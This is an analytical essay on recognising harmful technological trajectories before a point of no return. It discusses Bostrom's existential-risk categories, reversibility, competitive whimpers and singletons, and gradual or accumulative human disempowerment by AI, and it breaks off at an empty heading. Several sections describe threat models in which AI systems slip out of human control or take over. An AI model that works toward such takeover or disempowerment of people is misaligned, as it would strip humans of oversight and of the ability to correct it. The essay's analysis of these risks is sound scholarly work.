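# Recognising a harmful technological trajectory while it unfolds, and the role of reversibility

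## What it means to recognise a harmful course in time

New technologies change the societies that adopt them, and some of these changes cause unintended harm. Often people notice the harm and correct it. Sometimes they realise too late that development has taken a bad direction, or they realise early but cannot turn back. Philosophers, economists, climate scientists and AI researchers have written about this danger. They disagree about how likely people are to notice it and how much noticing would help.

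A technology's trajectory is the path that the technology and the society using it follow over time, including where that path leads if nobody intervenes. A trajectory can therefore be harmful while present conditions are still tolerable. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues wrote in *Climate tipping points* (2019) that past warming may already have committed future generations to about ten metres of sea-level rise. Nearly all of that rise is still to come and would take thousands of years.

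The worst trajectories end in existential catastrophe, which, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it were worldwide and permanent. Reversibility is therefore part of the definition. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to potential "for desirable future development", so even a rich and growing civilisation could count as an existential catastrophe if it grew into something worthless.

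Philosophers have not settled on one definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether to define it by how things turn out or by humanity's prospects at the time. If prospects are what count, the loss might be one of potential or of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The choice of definition affects when a catastrophe counts as having happened, because expected value can collapse when the probabilities shift, even if nothing visible changes at that moment.

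Bostrom also held that trial and error is unworkable for existential risks, since nobody can learn from the error. That is plainly true of the catastrophe itself, but it is much harder to say whether people could learn from errors made in the years leading up to it.

The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer stop or undo a harmful course. It may come long before the visible disaster. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people planning their careers around AI risk should care about the day they lose the ability to reduce that risk, which might come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that every attempt to slow them down fails politically. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years,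 in which case a single date is only an approximation.

### Four things called noticing

"Noticing" a harmful course can mean seeing that something has changed, judging the change to be harmful, tracing it to its cause, or agreeing to act. These may happen years apart, and a society can do one without the others.

Climate scientists formally distinguish detection from attribution. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines detection as demonstrating that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason. Under later IPCC guidance, the probability that internal variability alone produced the change should be small, for instance below 10%. Attribution is the further step of weighing several possible causes against one another and attaching a level of confidence to the answer.

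Neither procedure shows whether a change is harmful. A survey could establish beyond doubt that people spend less time together than their parents did, without showing whether they have lost something or got what they wanted.

Recognising a problem does not guarantee agreement to act on it. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), the geographer Jared Diamond writes that a group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Soil fertility is one of his examples of failed perception. In Australia and on the island of Mangareva, rain had leached most of the nutrients out of the ground, but nutrients are invisible and chemical analysis of soil is a modern technique. Tasmania's foxes illustrate a later failure. The government debated and delayed until about June 2002, when it committed a million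 dollars to eliminating them. Diamond judged that there was by then a considerable risk that the money was too little and too late.

Foreseeing a harmful course does not guarantee that anyone will act to stop it. Bostrom notes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though observers had predicted it.

### The timing condition

A simple inequality puts these delays together. Let N be the time at which people have recognised the harm well enough to begin responding, L the number of years the response takes, and R the point of no return, by which the response has to be complete. Correction then requires

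**N + L < R**

Suppose a society adopts an industrial chemical in year 0 and recognises in year 12 that the chemical is doing serious damage. Phasing it out takes ten years, so the phase-out ends in year 22, two years after reversal becomes impossible.

By year 12 it is too late to prevent irreversible damage, although the situation may not look hopeless because the damage will stay reversible for another eight years. The last useful date to start the phase-out was R − L, or year 10, and nobody had recognised the problem by then. To succeed, the society would have had to recognise the harm before year 10, finish the phase-out in under eight years, or choose a chemical whose effects stayed reversible beyond year 22. A year gained in any of these ways counts equally in the inequality.

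L is easy to underestimate. If N marks only the first detection of a change, L must include the time spent arguing over whether the change is bad, what causes it and who should pay. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, a dangerous AI system is still confined and has harmed nobody, but other developers will soon build their own and there is not enough time left to convince them of the risk.

Lenton and colleagues published an equivalent test for climate policy. They define urgency as the reaction time to an alert divided by the intervention time left, and conclude that control is lost once this ratio exceeds one. In the chemical example, the ratio is 10 divided by 8, or 1.25. Climate tipping points are thresholds beyond which a change feeds itself. For these, they put the reaction time at 30 years at best, the time needed to bring net emissions to zero. They argue that the intervention time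 left may already have shrunk towards zero.

They then multiply urgency by risk (probability times damage) to get a measure of emergency. As the time left approaches zero, the calculated emergency grows without limit, even though action by then can hardly prevent the event. They argue that society would still have some control over how fast the damage arrives. For example, ice sheets past their tipping point might take ten thousand years to melt at 1.5°C of warming and less than a thousand above 2°C. A society that misses the deadline can therefore still benefit from acting, though less than it could have before.

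In real cases nobody knows R exactly. When Lenton and colleagues wrote, estimates of how much forest the Amazon could lose before reaching a tipping point ranged from 20% to 40%, and about 17% had been lost since 1970. At the average pace of those decades, the lower threshold was roughly nine years away and the upper one more than sixty. A response that took twenty years would be too late if the lower estimate was right, but would finish well before the tipping point if the upper one was. The pace of loss also depends heavily on policy, so these dates are even less certain.

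### Which catastrophes leave time

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. They differ a good deal in how much time they leave. Three of the definitions refer to posthumanity, the far more technologically advanced condition he thought humanity could reach.

A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life from Earth. Examples include nuclear war, an engineered virus and self-replicating nanomachines. The disaster leaves almost no time to react, so any useful warning has to come from the build-up. Observers can count warheads, and astronomers who spotted an asteroid early would have a good chance of diverting it. A few bangs would give no warning. If a particle experiment could destabilise the vacuum, which current physics suggests it cannot, the destruction would spread at the speed of light.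 Runaway global warming fits this class slightly less well, because Bostrom hoped that people would have technical countermeasures by the time it became truly dangerous.

A crunch leaves people alive but permanently prevents them from reaching posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after using up the easily mined coal, oil and metals that a second industrial revolution would need, or a world government might use surveillance to make successful revolt impossible. People would have plenty of time to notice the stagnation, but they would find it harder to tell that it was permanent, because progress has stalled or gone backwards for long periods in many places.

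In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. A single uploaded mind (a human mind running on a computer) might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else and imposed its own preferences. This could happen suddenly, whereas a repressive world regime could produce the same result more slowly and in full view. Recognising a shriek is difficult partly because it requires judgement. As Bostrom concedes, nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

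In a whimper, the slowest of the four, a posthuman civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably to a state in which little or nothing of value remains. Although people could observe it for longer than the others, they may have the least time to act. Bostrom thought that near-term choices might decide whether civilisation starts on this course, and that people might then find it difficult or impossible to stop. In the inequality, R could fall within decades even though the end is very far off. This is the basis for Bostrom's argument that a harmful direction may be fixed before people can see it.

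### Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

The irreversibility that matters for a decision is how much of its effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed course. In a broader sense, every loss is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never have the afternoon back, and says this broader sense is unhelpful.

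Some effects are physically impossible to undo, and the standard example is the extinction of a species. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this categorical sense of "irreversible" from a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible only on the timescales that people care about.

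People could undo other effects, but nobody will pay what it would cost. Buhr and colleagues cite ecologists who call effects "irreversible" when they are too costly to reverse, and others who observe that reversibility often depends on public support as well as money.

Politics or competition can also be the obstacle, even when the means and the money exist. Kokotajlo's example of profitable AI systems is political. Bostrom imagines a competitive case, in which societies want to protect activities that they value but that bring no economic return. Any society that pays for this protection falls behind those that don't, so all of them might dislike the outcome, yet none could escape it by acting alone.

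The right response depends on what makes a harmful course hard to reverse. Research can lower the cost of reversal, and a treaty may end a race, but prevention is the only option when reversal is physically impossible. What counts as impossible can also change. Some researchers now say they could bring back extinct species, and if so, extinction would no longer be the standard example of physically irreversible harm.

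In the doctoral thesis *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Jan Bergen (2017) instead defines a technology as reversible if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes. A country that closes its last reactor has stopped using nuclear power, but it still has waste that stays hazardous for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. The single R in the timing condition obscures the fact that the last date for stopping a technology and the last date for repairing its effects may be far apart.

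The reversibility of a choice depends on how fully and how quickly its effects would fade or people could undo them, and at what cost. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke them and whether anything can substitute for what was lost.

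Michael Aird (posting as MichaelA, 2023, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*) distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that people have to reverse actively. Suppose campaigners draw politicians' attention to an issue and later regret it. If they stop, other business will probably push the issue down the agenda. Even if it stays prominent, it might have become prominent a few years later anyway, so the difference the campaign made still shrinks. Aird expects this kind of fading to matter more than deliberate reversal, largely because he could think of few cases where deliberate reversal would achieve much without misleading people or doing something equally dubious. But his examples are mostly advocacy and field-building. Physical infrastructure such as a power grid does not fade in this way, so deliberate reversal may well matter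 more there.

Whether a change counts as irreversible depends as much on the timescale as on the mechanism. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from successive IPCC reports. The Fifth Assessment Report calls a change irreversible if the system's natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change did. The Sixth compares recovery time with whatever timescale is of interest. Damage that builds up over ten years and heals in sixty is irreversible under the first definition. Under the second, it is reversible for a planner who thinks in centuries but irreversible for one who thinks in decades. About three-quarters of the 91 articles in the review that made substantive use of the terms "reversible" and "irreversible" did not define them.

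Because reversibility comes in degrees, the timing condition can also be less strict. If repair gets slowly more expensive after year 20, a response two years late costs more but can still work, whereas it would be too late to save a species whose last breeding pair died in year 20.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement about harmful trajectories concerns four questions. Does the harm show while the technology is still easy to change, or only after much depends on it? If it does show, would the people living through it judge it to be harm, given that their standards may have shifted along the way? Could they then act, despite vested interests in the technology and rivals who would continue with it? If they did act, how much of the damage could they undo? The answers to the first two questions largely determine N, the third determines L, and the fourth determines R.

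## Bostrom's case that a harmful direction may be fixed before it shows

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave reasons to doubt that people would have plenty of time to stop a whimper, even though it would unfold slowly. He described societies that grow richer and more capable while everything worth caring about disappears from them, and he argued that competition could make such a course very hard to leave.

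### Why past progress proves little

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, named after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, past success gives good grounds for thinking that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep leading in desirable directions. The record does look encouraging. Primitive life evolved into creatures with minds, language and reason, and the last few centuries brought billions of people longer lives and far more knowledge.

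His first objection is that much of this may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life emerges, it dies out before producing anyone who can wonder about their origins. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken line of ancestors that survived, just as humans do. Observers in a universe where life nearly always succeeds would see the same thing. This is an observation selection effect, because only the successful planets have observers to collect the evidence.

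An optimistic hypothesis might be that 90% of planets with life eventually produce observers, and a pessimistic one that 0.1% do. If an outside astronomer picked a planet with life at random and later found observers there, that finding would be 900 times more probable under the optimistic hypothesis. The planet's own inhabitants cannot use that ratio. They could never have found themselves on a planet where life had died out, so they were certain to see a successful history under either hypothesis, and seeing one gives them no evidence about which is true.

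In 2002 Bostrom wrote that this reasoning holds only if there are enough Earth-like planets for some observers to be likely even when the odds on each planet are poor. If there were only ten, the pessimistic hypothesis would give about a 1% chance of any observers, so the existence of observers would count strongly in favour of optimism. He also warned that the theory of selection effects was still unsettled.

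The selection effect is also less of a problem for evidence from recent history. It applies only to what had to happen for observers to exist, and observers would have existed in 1750 and in 2000 whether or not living standards rose in between. The rise in living standards is therefore still some evidence that technological development tends to go well.

The second objection also applies to recent history. A good trend may depend on conditions that later end, and Bostrom thought modern prosperity depended on people wanting fewer children than they could have and on humans reproducing slowly. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for two centuries. The economist Thomas Malthus had predicted instead that extra income would lead to extra children until wages fell back.

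Humans evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce many descendants before birth control but no longer are. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a more direct desire for offspring or an aversion to contraception. Cultural change might have the same effect sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, grew rapidly because their women had nine children each on average.

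Technology could end the disequilibrium much faster. Bostrom's main example is uploaded minds. An upload could copy itself almost instantly and the copy would need no childhood, so the population might double within days. Suppose the population doubled every week while the economy doubled every four weeks, which would be very fast growth. After twelve weeks, 4,096 times as many uploads would share eight times as much output, and average income would have fallen to 1/512 of its starting level. Colonising space would not keep up with the population for long. Bostrom notes that even if people expanded in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow roughly with the square of time, whereas an unrestrained population grows exponentially.

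Bostrom's argument does not depend only on uploading, which is hypothetical. He had pointed out in 2002 that machine intelligences, like uploads, could reproduce almost instantly, and that they could redesign themselves to prepare for competition.

### How output could rise while value disappears

Bostrom offers two scenarios in which evolution continues towards greater complexity and still goes badly wrong. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads compete for work, and advances in neuroscience and AI make it possible to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more.

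An upload that does its accounts once a month then has little reason to know arithmetic, because it can rent time on a specialist module that does the job better. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life accordingly. Each purchase is sensible, and uploads that prefer to do everything themselves gradually lose ground to cheaper competitors.

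The economy at the end of this process might be enormous, with structures far more intelligent and intricate than anything that exists now, but possibly none of them would be conscious. People generally value companies and states for what they do for human beings, and do not suppose that a company feels anything itself. Bostrom calls a world containing only such organisations an "uninhabited society", and worries that its wealth would benefit nobody. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided that the machines are conscious and have lives that can go well or badly.

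In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, art, games and friendship come from dispositions that helped human ancestors to survive and reproduce, but those dispositions may stop helping. If a worker who never stops earns more than one who spends a tenth of the day dancing, and earnings pay for copies of the worker, each generation will contain a smaller proportion of dancers. Eventually, the fittest life might consist entirely of drab, repetitive labour.

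Neither scenario requires anyone to choose the outcome or even make a mistake. People make purchases and work longer hours to improve their own position, and the damage comes from everyone doing so. Economic statistics would not reveal the problem, because they would count a fee for rented arithmetic as output but omit the loss of anyone able to enjoy that output, which has no price. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, therefore recommends the neutral term "technological development" over "progress", since greater capability is not by definition an improvement.

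The argument assumes that valuable ways of living would stop being competitive, which may not happen. Bostrom concedes that minds of roughly human scope could be the most efficient. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need a matching executive module, in which case trading standard modules would be nearly useless. He sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurology, and computers would remove many of those limits.

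Bostrom considers whether play and art might also survive as advertising, but doubts that this would be enough. A peacock's tail advertises health because only a healthy bird can sustain it, and people may joke, dance and write poetry partly to show off qualities that are hard to observe directly. Future minds would presumably have qualities to advertise too. But many natural displays serve sexual selection, and uploads would copy themselves without sex. An auditor might inspect a mind directly using far fewer resources, just as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Besides, some extravagant displays are worth nothing in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of wealth in public.

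These replies make the hopeful possibilities less secure without ruling them out. That is enough for Bostrom, who wants to replace confidence that all will turn out well with agnosticism. He says that he is not predicting either scenario, and that there is no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution leads to either one by default.

The harm could also be particularly hard to see. Bostrom calls those who keep their consciousness and their interests "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. More efficient rivals might take their resources until they died out. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep everything they owned, and even multiply, while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom calls this a disaster even though nobody's life would have to get worse, because the rivals would use up space, energy and matter that could have supported many more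 worthwhile lives. In his 2002 paper, he wrote more cautiously that a purely relative decline might or might not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. Even people with perfect information could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

### How the direction could be fixed early

Bostrom was thinking of this kind of selection when he claimed in 2002 that near-term choices might put civilisation on a track to a whimper. Its early stages could be easy to overlook. Suppose that 1% of a population cares only about multiplying, and that this group grows 5% faster per generation than everyone else. After ten generations it still makes up only about 1.6% of the population. It reaches half after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188.

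The group needs more than 2,300 years to become a majority if a generation lasts 25 years, but less than two years if its members are uploads that copy themselves weekly. A society with ordinary human generations could study the trend for centuries before the group became large. With weekly copying, a society might not publish its first careful survey until the group was already a majority.

But under this kind of selection, the direction becomes fixed only when nobody can change the conditions that favour the group. In the timing condition, R falls at that moment, whatever the group's size. In the tenth generation the group is small, and the other 98% could still tax it or limit its copying.

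Bostrom describes several ways a harmful direction could become fixed while eudaemonic agents are still numerous. One is a race to colonise space, an idea he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Selection would favour colonisers that used everything they had to send out more probes, and the fastest would take resources that nobody yet owned. People who later regretted the race would struggle to recall probes already on their way. Bostrom also suggests that powerful non-eudaemonic agents might influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Those agents would then partly control the obvious means of restraining them, which could prevent correction.

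A country that expected to fall behind its competitors might cut back on its eudaemonic activities before any country had actually lost. Bostrom notes that such anticipation could immediately bring about changes that would otherwise take a long time. This would make the trend easier to see, but it would also remove the time to respond that a slower process would have allowed.

For these reasons Bostrom thought that the only feasible way to avoid a whimper might be to keep the process from starting. He allowed that it might be merely difficult to halt, in which case a society that notices late could still gain by trying. He also called his eleven-step argument a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. The steps describe how a direction could be fixed early, but they don't establish how likely that is, when the point of no return would come, or whether it would come before the harm was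 visible.

### What trial and error can still do

Bostrom's rejection of trial and error supports the same conclusion. People learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters because these happened repeatedly and the survivors adapted. People cannot learn from existential catastrophes this way, so Bostrom argued that they have to anticipate new kinds of threat, take decisive preventive action and accept its moral and economic costs. He doubted that existing institutions or people's instinctive fear were suited to this, since both developed in response to smaller dangers.

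This reasoning is strongest for a bang, in which the first serious error could leave no chance to learn from it. A whimper has intermediate stages. If uploads began renting executive modules to run their lives, others could watch what happened to the first thousand and decide not to follow. Trial and error would still fail if the early results looked good, as they might if outsourcing raised everyone's income, or if people saw the problem but competition kept them from stopping.

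In 2009, Bostrom replied to a paper on nanotechnology in which Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had argued that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction. They thought it required a foundation of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present and institutions that can adapt in time. Bostrom agreed that flexible plans are often sensible, and that simply reacting quickly sometimes is too. But he pointed out that each of these approaches relies on prediction. Lessons from experience are useful only if they will still apply, and close attention to the present helps only if the present contains clues to what comes next. There might also be traps that people could avoid only through foresight.

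That reply is sound, but it shows only that nobody can do without prediction entirely. It doesn't show that people could foresee what a civilisation's values will be in a thousand years.

### Acting early with little foresight

If prevention has to come before the process starts, it has to come when people know least about it. Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, argued that ethical assessment is hard at that stage because the long-term effects are unpredictable and the role of human agency in bringing a revolution about is itself problematic. Technological revolutions also change not only material conditions but culture and perhaps human nature, so the people who live with the results may not resemble those who made the choice.

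This creates a difficulty for Bostrom's argument. Someone in 1750 who wanted to prevent the worst consequences of industrialisation would have had to identify them before there were any factories to study, and might easily have prevented the wrong thing. A policy of early prevention could do a lot of harm if it blocked useful technologies because of mistaken forecasts.

Bostrom's partial answer is that some features of the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future. For example, people may know where a traveller will be five hours into her journey without knowing where she will be after one. His Technological Completion Conjecture similarly holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Physics and computer simulation can already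 indicate what some of those capabilities are. How people will use them is much harder to foresee, because it depends on laws, culture, chance and the order in which the technologies arrive.

If the conjecture is true, a society that refuses to develop a possible technology only delays it. For example, if copying minds is physically possible, someone would eventually learn to do it. In 2002, Bostrom already doubted that anyone could permanently prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. His example was to deploy defences against destructive nanomachines before many countries could build the machines.

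An equivalent defence against an evolutionary whimper is harder to identify, because no vaccine or shield can protect people from being outcompeted by slightly more productive rivals. Protection would have to come from institutions that change what competition rewards, and these would need to be in place before fast copying began.

### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could steer

Bostrom considers two remedies for a bad default course that people have foreseen. The simpler is to stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Error-correcting codes and repeated checks could eliminate random mutations when minds are copied. But people also change as they learn, enhance their abilities or combine modules in new ways, and stopping all of that might require a static society in which nobody may experiment. More immediately, some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and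 give up leisure if they could. Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population, so he gave this remedy at most a supporting role.

The alternative is to change which kinds of agent flourish. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their faculties together, so that outsourcing continues where it is most useful. A government could instead ban outsourcing, but that would be expensive because outsourcing is more efficient for many tasks. The government would not need to eliminate non-eudaemonic agents, since some would be harmless and others helpful. Robots without feelings, for instance, might add more to the world's total resources than they took.

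Bostrom thinks eudaemonic life would need a subsidy because the market would undersupply it, even if people who care about it could spend their own money on it. Thieves or biased laws might transfer their property to more productive agents. Preferences could also drift over the generations, and the eudaemonic population would shrink unless as many people drifted back as drifted away. (He suggests that people might appoint a trusted overseer to undo changes to their own minds.) Finally, even if a million people wanted eudaemonic life to survive into the far future, each might spend the money on something else, knowing that a single contribution would make almost no difference.

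A single country could suppress selection at home with the tax and the subsidy, but it would sacrifice some growth and still face selection between countries. If one of two equally large powers grows by 5% a year and the other, which protects eudaemonic life, grows by 4%, the protective power will be about fifty times richer after a century, but its share of their combined output will have fallen from half to about 28%. After five centuries its share will be less than 1%. At some point its rival may be strong enough to take what it has, or its own citizens may demand that it drop the policy to keep up.

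Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy going. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. With no external competitors, it could give up some productivity indefinitely.

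In the example of the two powers, much also depends on the speed of growth. With ordinary economic growth, local protection could last for a very long time, and the countries would have centuries to negotiate. If populations of uploads can double in a week, a country that acts alone may have no time to persuade others. The claim that local correction fails is therefore much more convincing for a world of uploads than for one in which economies grow by a few per cent a year.

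Bostrom's conclusion that only a singleton could steer evolution is also milder than it first appears, because he defines the term broadly. It covers a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that ensures its own enforcement. His conclusion is therefore close to saying that only lasting worldwide coordination could steer evolution. He points out that the scope of human cooperation has grown over history, and that a series of cataclysms might speed this up by demonstrating the drawbacks of a divided world.

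Bostrom also considers how eudaemonic agents might survive competition without any deliberate plan. Agents at war might form verifiably permanent alliances, perhaps by scanning one another's minds, and some eudaemonic agents could negotiate good terms with the winning side and be secure after its victory. Bostrom regards this route as wasteful and dangerous, and the winning alliance would itself be a singleton.

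A singleton would make it easier to reverse other developments. It could allow experiments and intervene if one went badly. In the timing condition, this would move R later for the slow harms that worry Bostrom, and people could again learn from their mistakes.

A singleton's own mistakes might be impossible to correct, because an agency that can prevent every threat to its supremacy can also prevent its subjects from replacing it. Creating a singleton to escape one irreversible course could therefore lead to another irreversible course, and Bostrom acknowledges that it could increase the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent.

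Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that a singleton would remove nine-tenths of the risk of an evolutionary whimper but add a 12% risk of permanent oppression. If the whimper otherwise had a 40% chance, the singleton would cut the combined risk to 16%. If that chance were only 10%, the singleton would raise the combined risk to 13%. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no separate figure for either of these dangers. In the 2004 paper, he left open the separate question of which policies to promote now.

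## The case that people could lose influence to AI without a clear alarm

Bostrom's scenarios rely mostly on uploaded minds that can copy themselves within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss that needs neither uploads nor a sudden jump in AI capability. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals keep replacing people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and humans as a whole slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible, and that economic growth could hide it.

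### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues make their argument in six steps. They start from the claim that economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They call such systems "aligned", a word AI researchers normally use for AI systems that do what people want.

In this argument, two kinds of influence keep these systems aligned. One is explicit control, which people exercise when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which arises because the systems need human work and thought to function. For example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has the money because somebody needs her work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them fairly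 content. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever lived without it.

The closest real parallel is the "rentier state", a country whose government is funded by oil revenue or similar income. Such a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it can more easily ignore them. But it still needs human officials and soldiers, a dependence that AI might also remove.

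The third step is that both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces people. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the business without the strikers, and so does a boycott if the boycotters have hardly any money. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which sums are worth doing, and AI may take over that decision too.

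Fourth, AI could follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. Media companies already test versions of their content to find the most addictive, and AI could try far more of them. Fifth, the systems affect one another, so a company can use its profits to lobby for rules that increase them. Finally, if the economy, culture and the state all drift away from what people want, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues regard that as an existential catastrophe.

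### Whether people would notice and coordinate

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice all this and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily".

People could miss their loss of influence partly because much of the news would be good. Output would grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve. In a simplified model adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early part of automation and collapse shortly before AI takes over the last tasks, so anyone who relied on wages as a warning would be reassured until quite late.

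There might also be no particular day when people handed over power. Politicians could keep passing laws while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Elections would continue, but citizens would get much of their news and analysis from AI, and an official who wanted to review an AI system's decisions might need another AI system to understand them.

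People who did notice would face opponents with growing resources. If voters wanted the government to protect human jobs, companies that earned more by replacing their workers could spend the extra money on lobbying against it and on persuading the public. The tobacco industry did both for decades. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and that reason becomes stronger as their expected profits grow.

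Complaints might also stop having any effect. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have influence partly because they can withhold something that others need. If AI supplies the labour, the tax revenue and the security forces, these groups have much less to withhold. A government with good enough surveillance might predict and prevent protests. L in the timing condition could then become too long for even early recognition to help.

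Some remedies could make people more dependent. A government might tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then rely on the government for their living, and because it would no longer rely on their taxes, they would have little leverage if it later cut the payments. If instead only some countries restricted AI, the most powerful economies might eventually be those whose people had the least influence.

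These mechanisms better explain why people would fail to coordinate than why they would fail to notice. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out opposition and conflict. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

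### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The loss would be easier to notice in some forms than in others. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy's measured wealth is high. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop serving customers with little to spend.

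Relative loss of influence is harder to see because nobody's life has to get worse. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Someone who counted artworks would think these cultures were flourishing but wouldn't learn how much influence their members had.

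Absolute disempowerment would be obvious to its victims, but perhaps only after they had lost the means to resist. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rising prices for resource-intensive goods might be an early sign. But people could easily miss this sign in an average price index if entertainment and advice became almost free while housing and food became expensive.

Kulveit and colleagues say relative disempowerment would in itself be an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct most resources to its own ends. As with Bostrom's shrinking eudaemonic population, someone could accept all the facts and still disagree that this is a catastrophe. The more practical worry is that people without bargaining power stay comfortable only as long as others allow it. Owning capital may not protect them. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong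 position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But this example supports only the claim about relative disempowerment, because the landowners did not generally go hungry.

### Collapse after many small harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. An accumulative catastrophe would come with plenty of alarms, because AI would cause many smaller disruptions. These would gradually weaken society's resilience until an event that a healthier society would have survived caused an irreversible collapse.

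Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People no longer trust what they are told, which hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

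People in this scenario would know about the job losses, the fake videos and the earlier cyberattacks, but they might not realise how much less able they had become to cope with the next shock. Kasirzadeh also allows for partial recoveries, which could easily persuade people that the worst was over.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic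 risk. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which early signals would reveal them.

The monitoring that suits her scenario could be misleading in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Her regulators would look for failures that became more frequent or took longer to repair. If AI ran hospitals and power grids better than people had, those figures would improve while human influence declined.

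### When the results still look good

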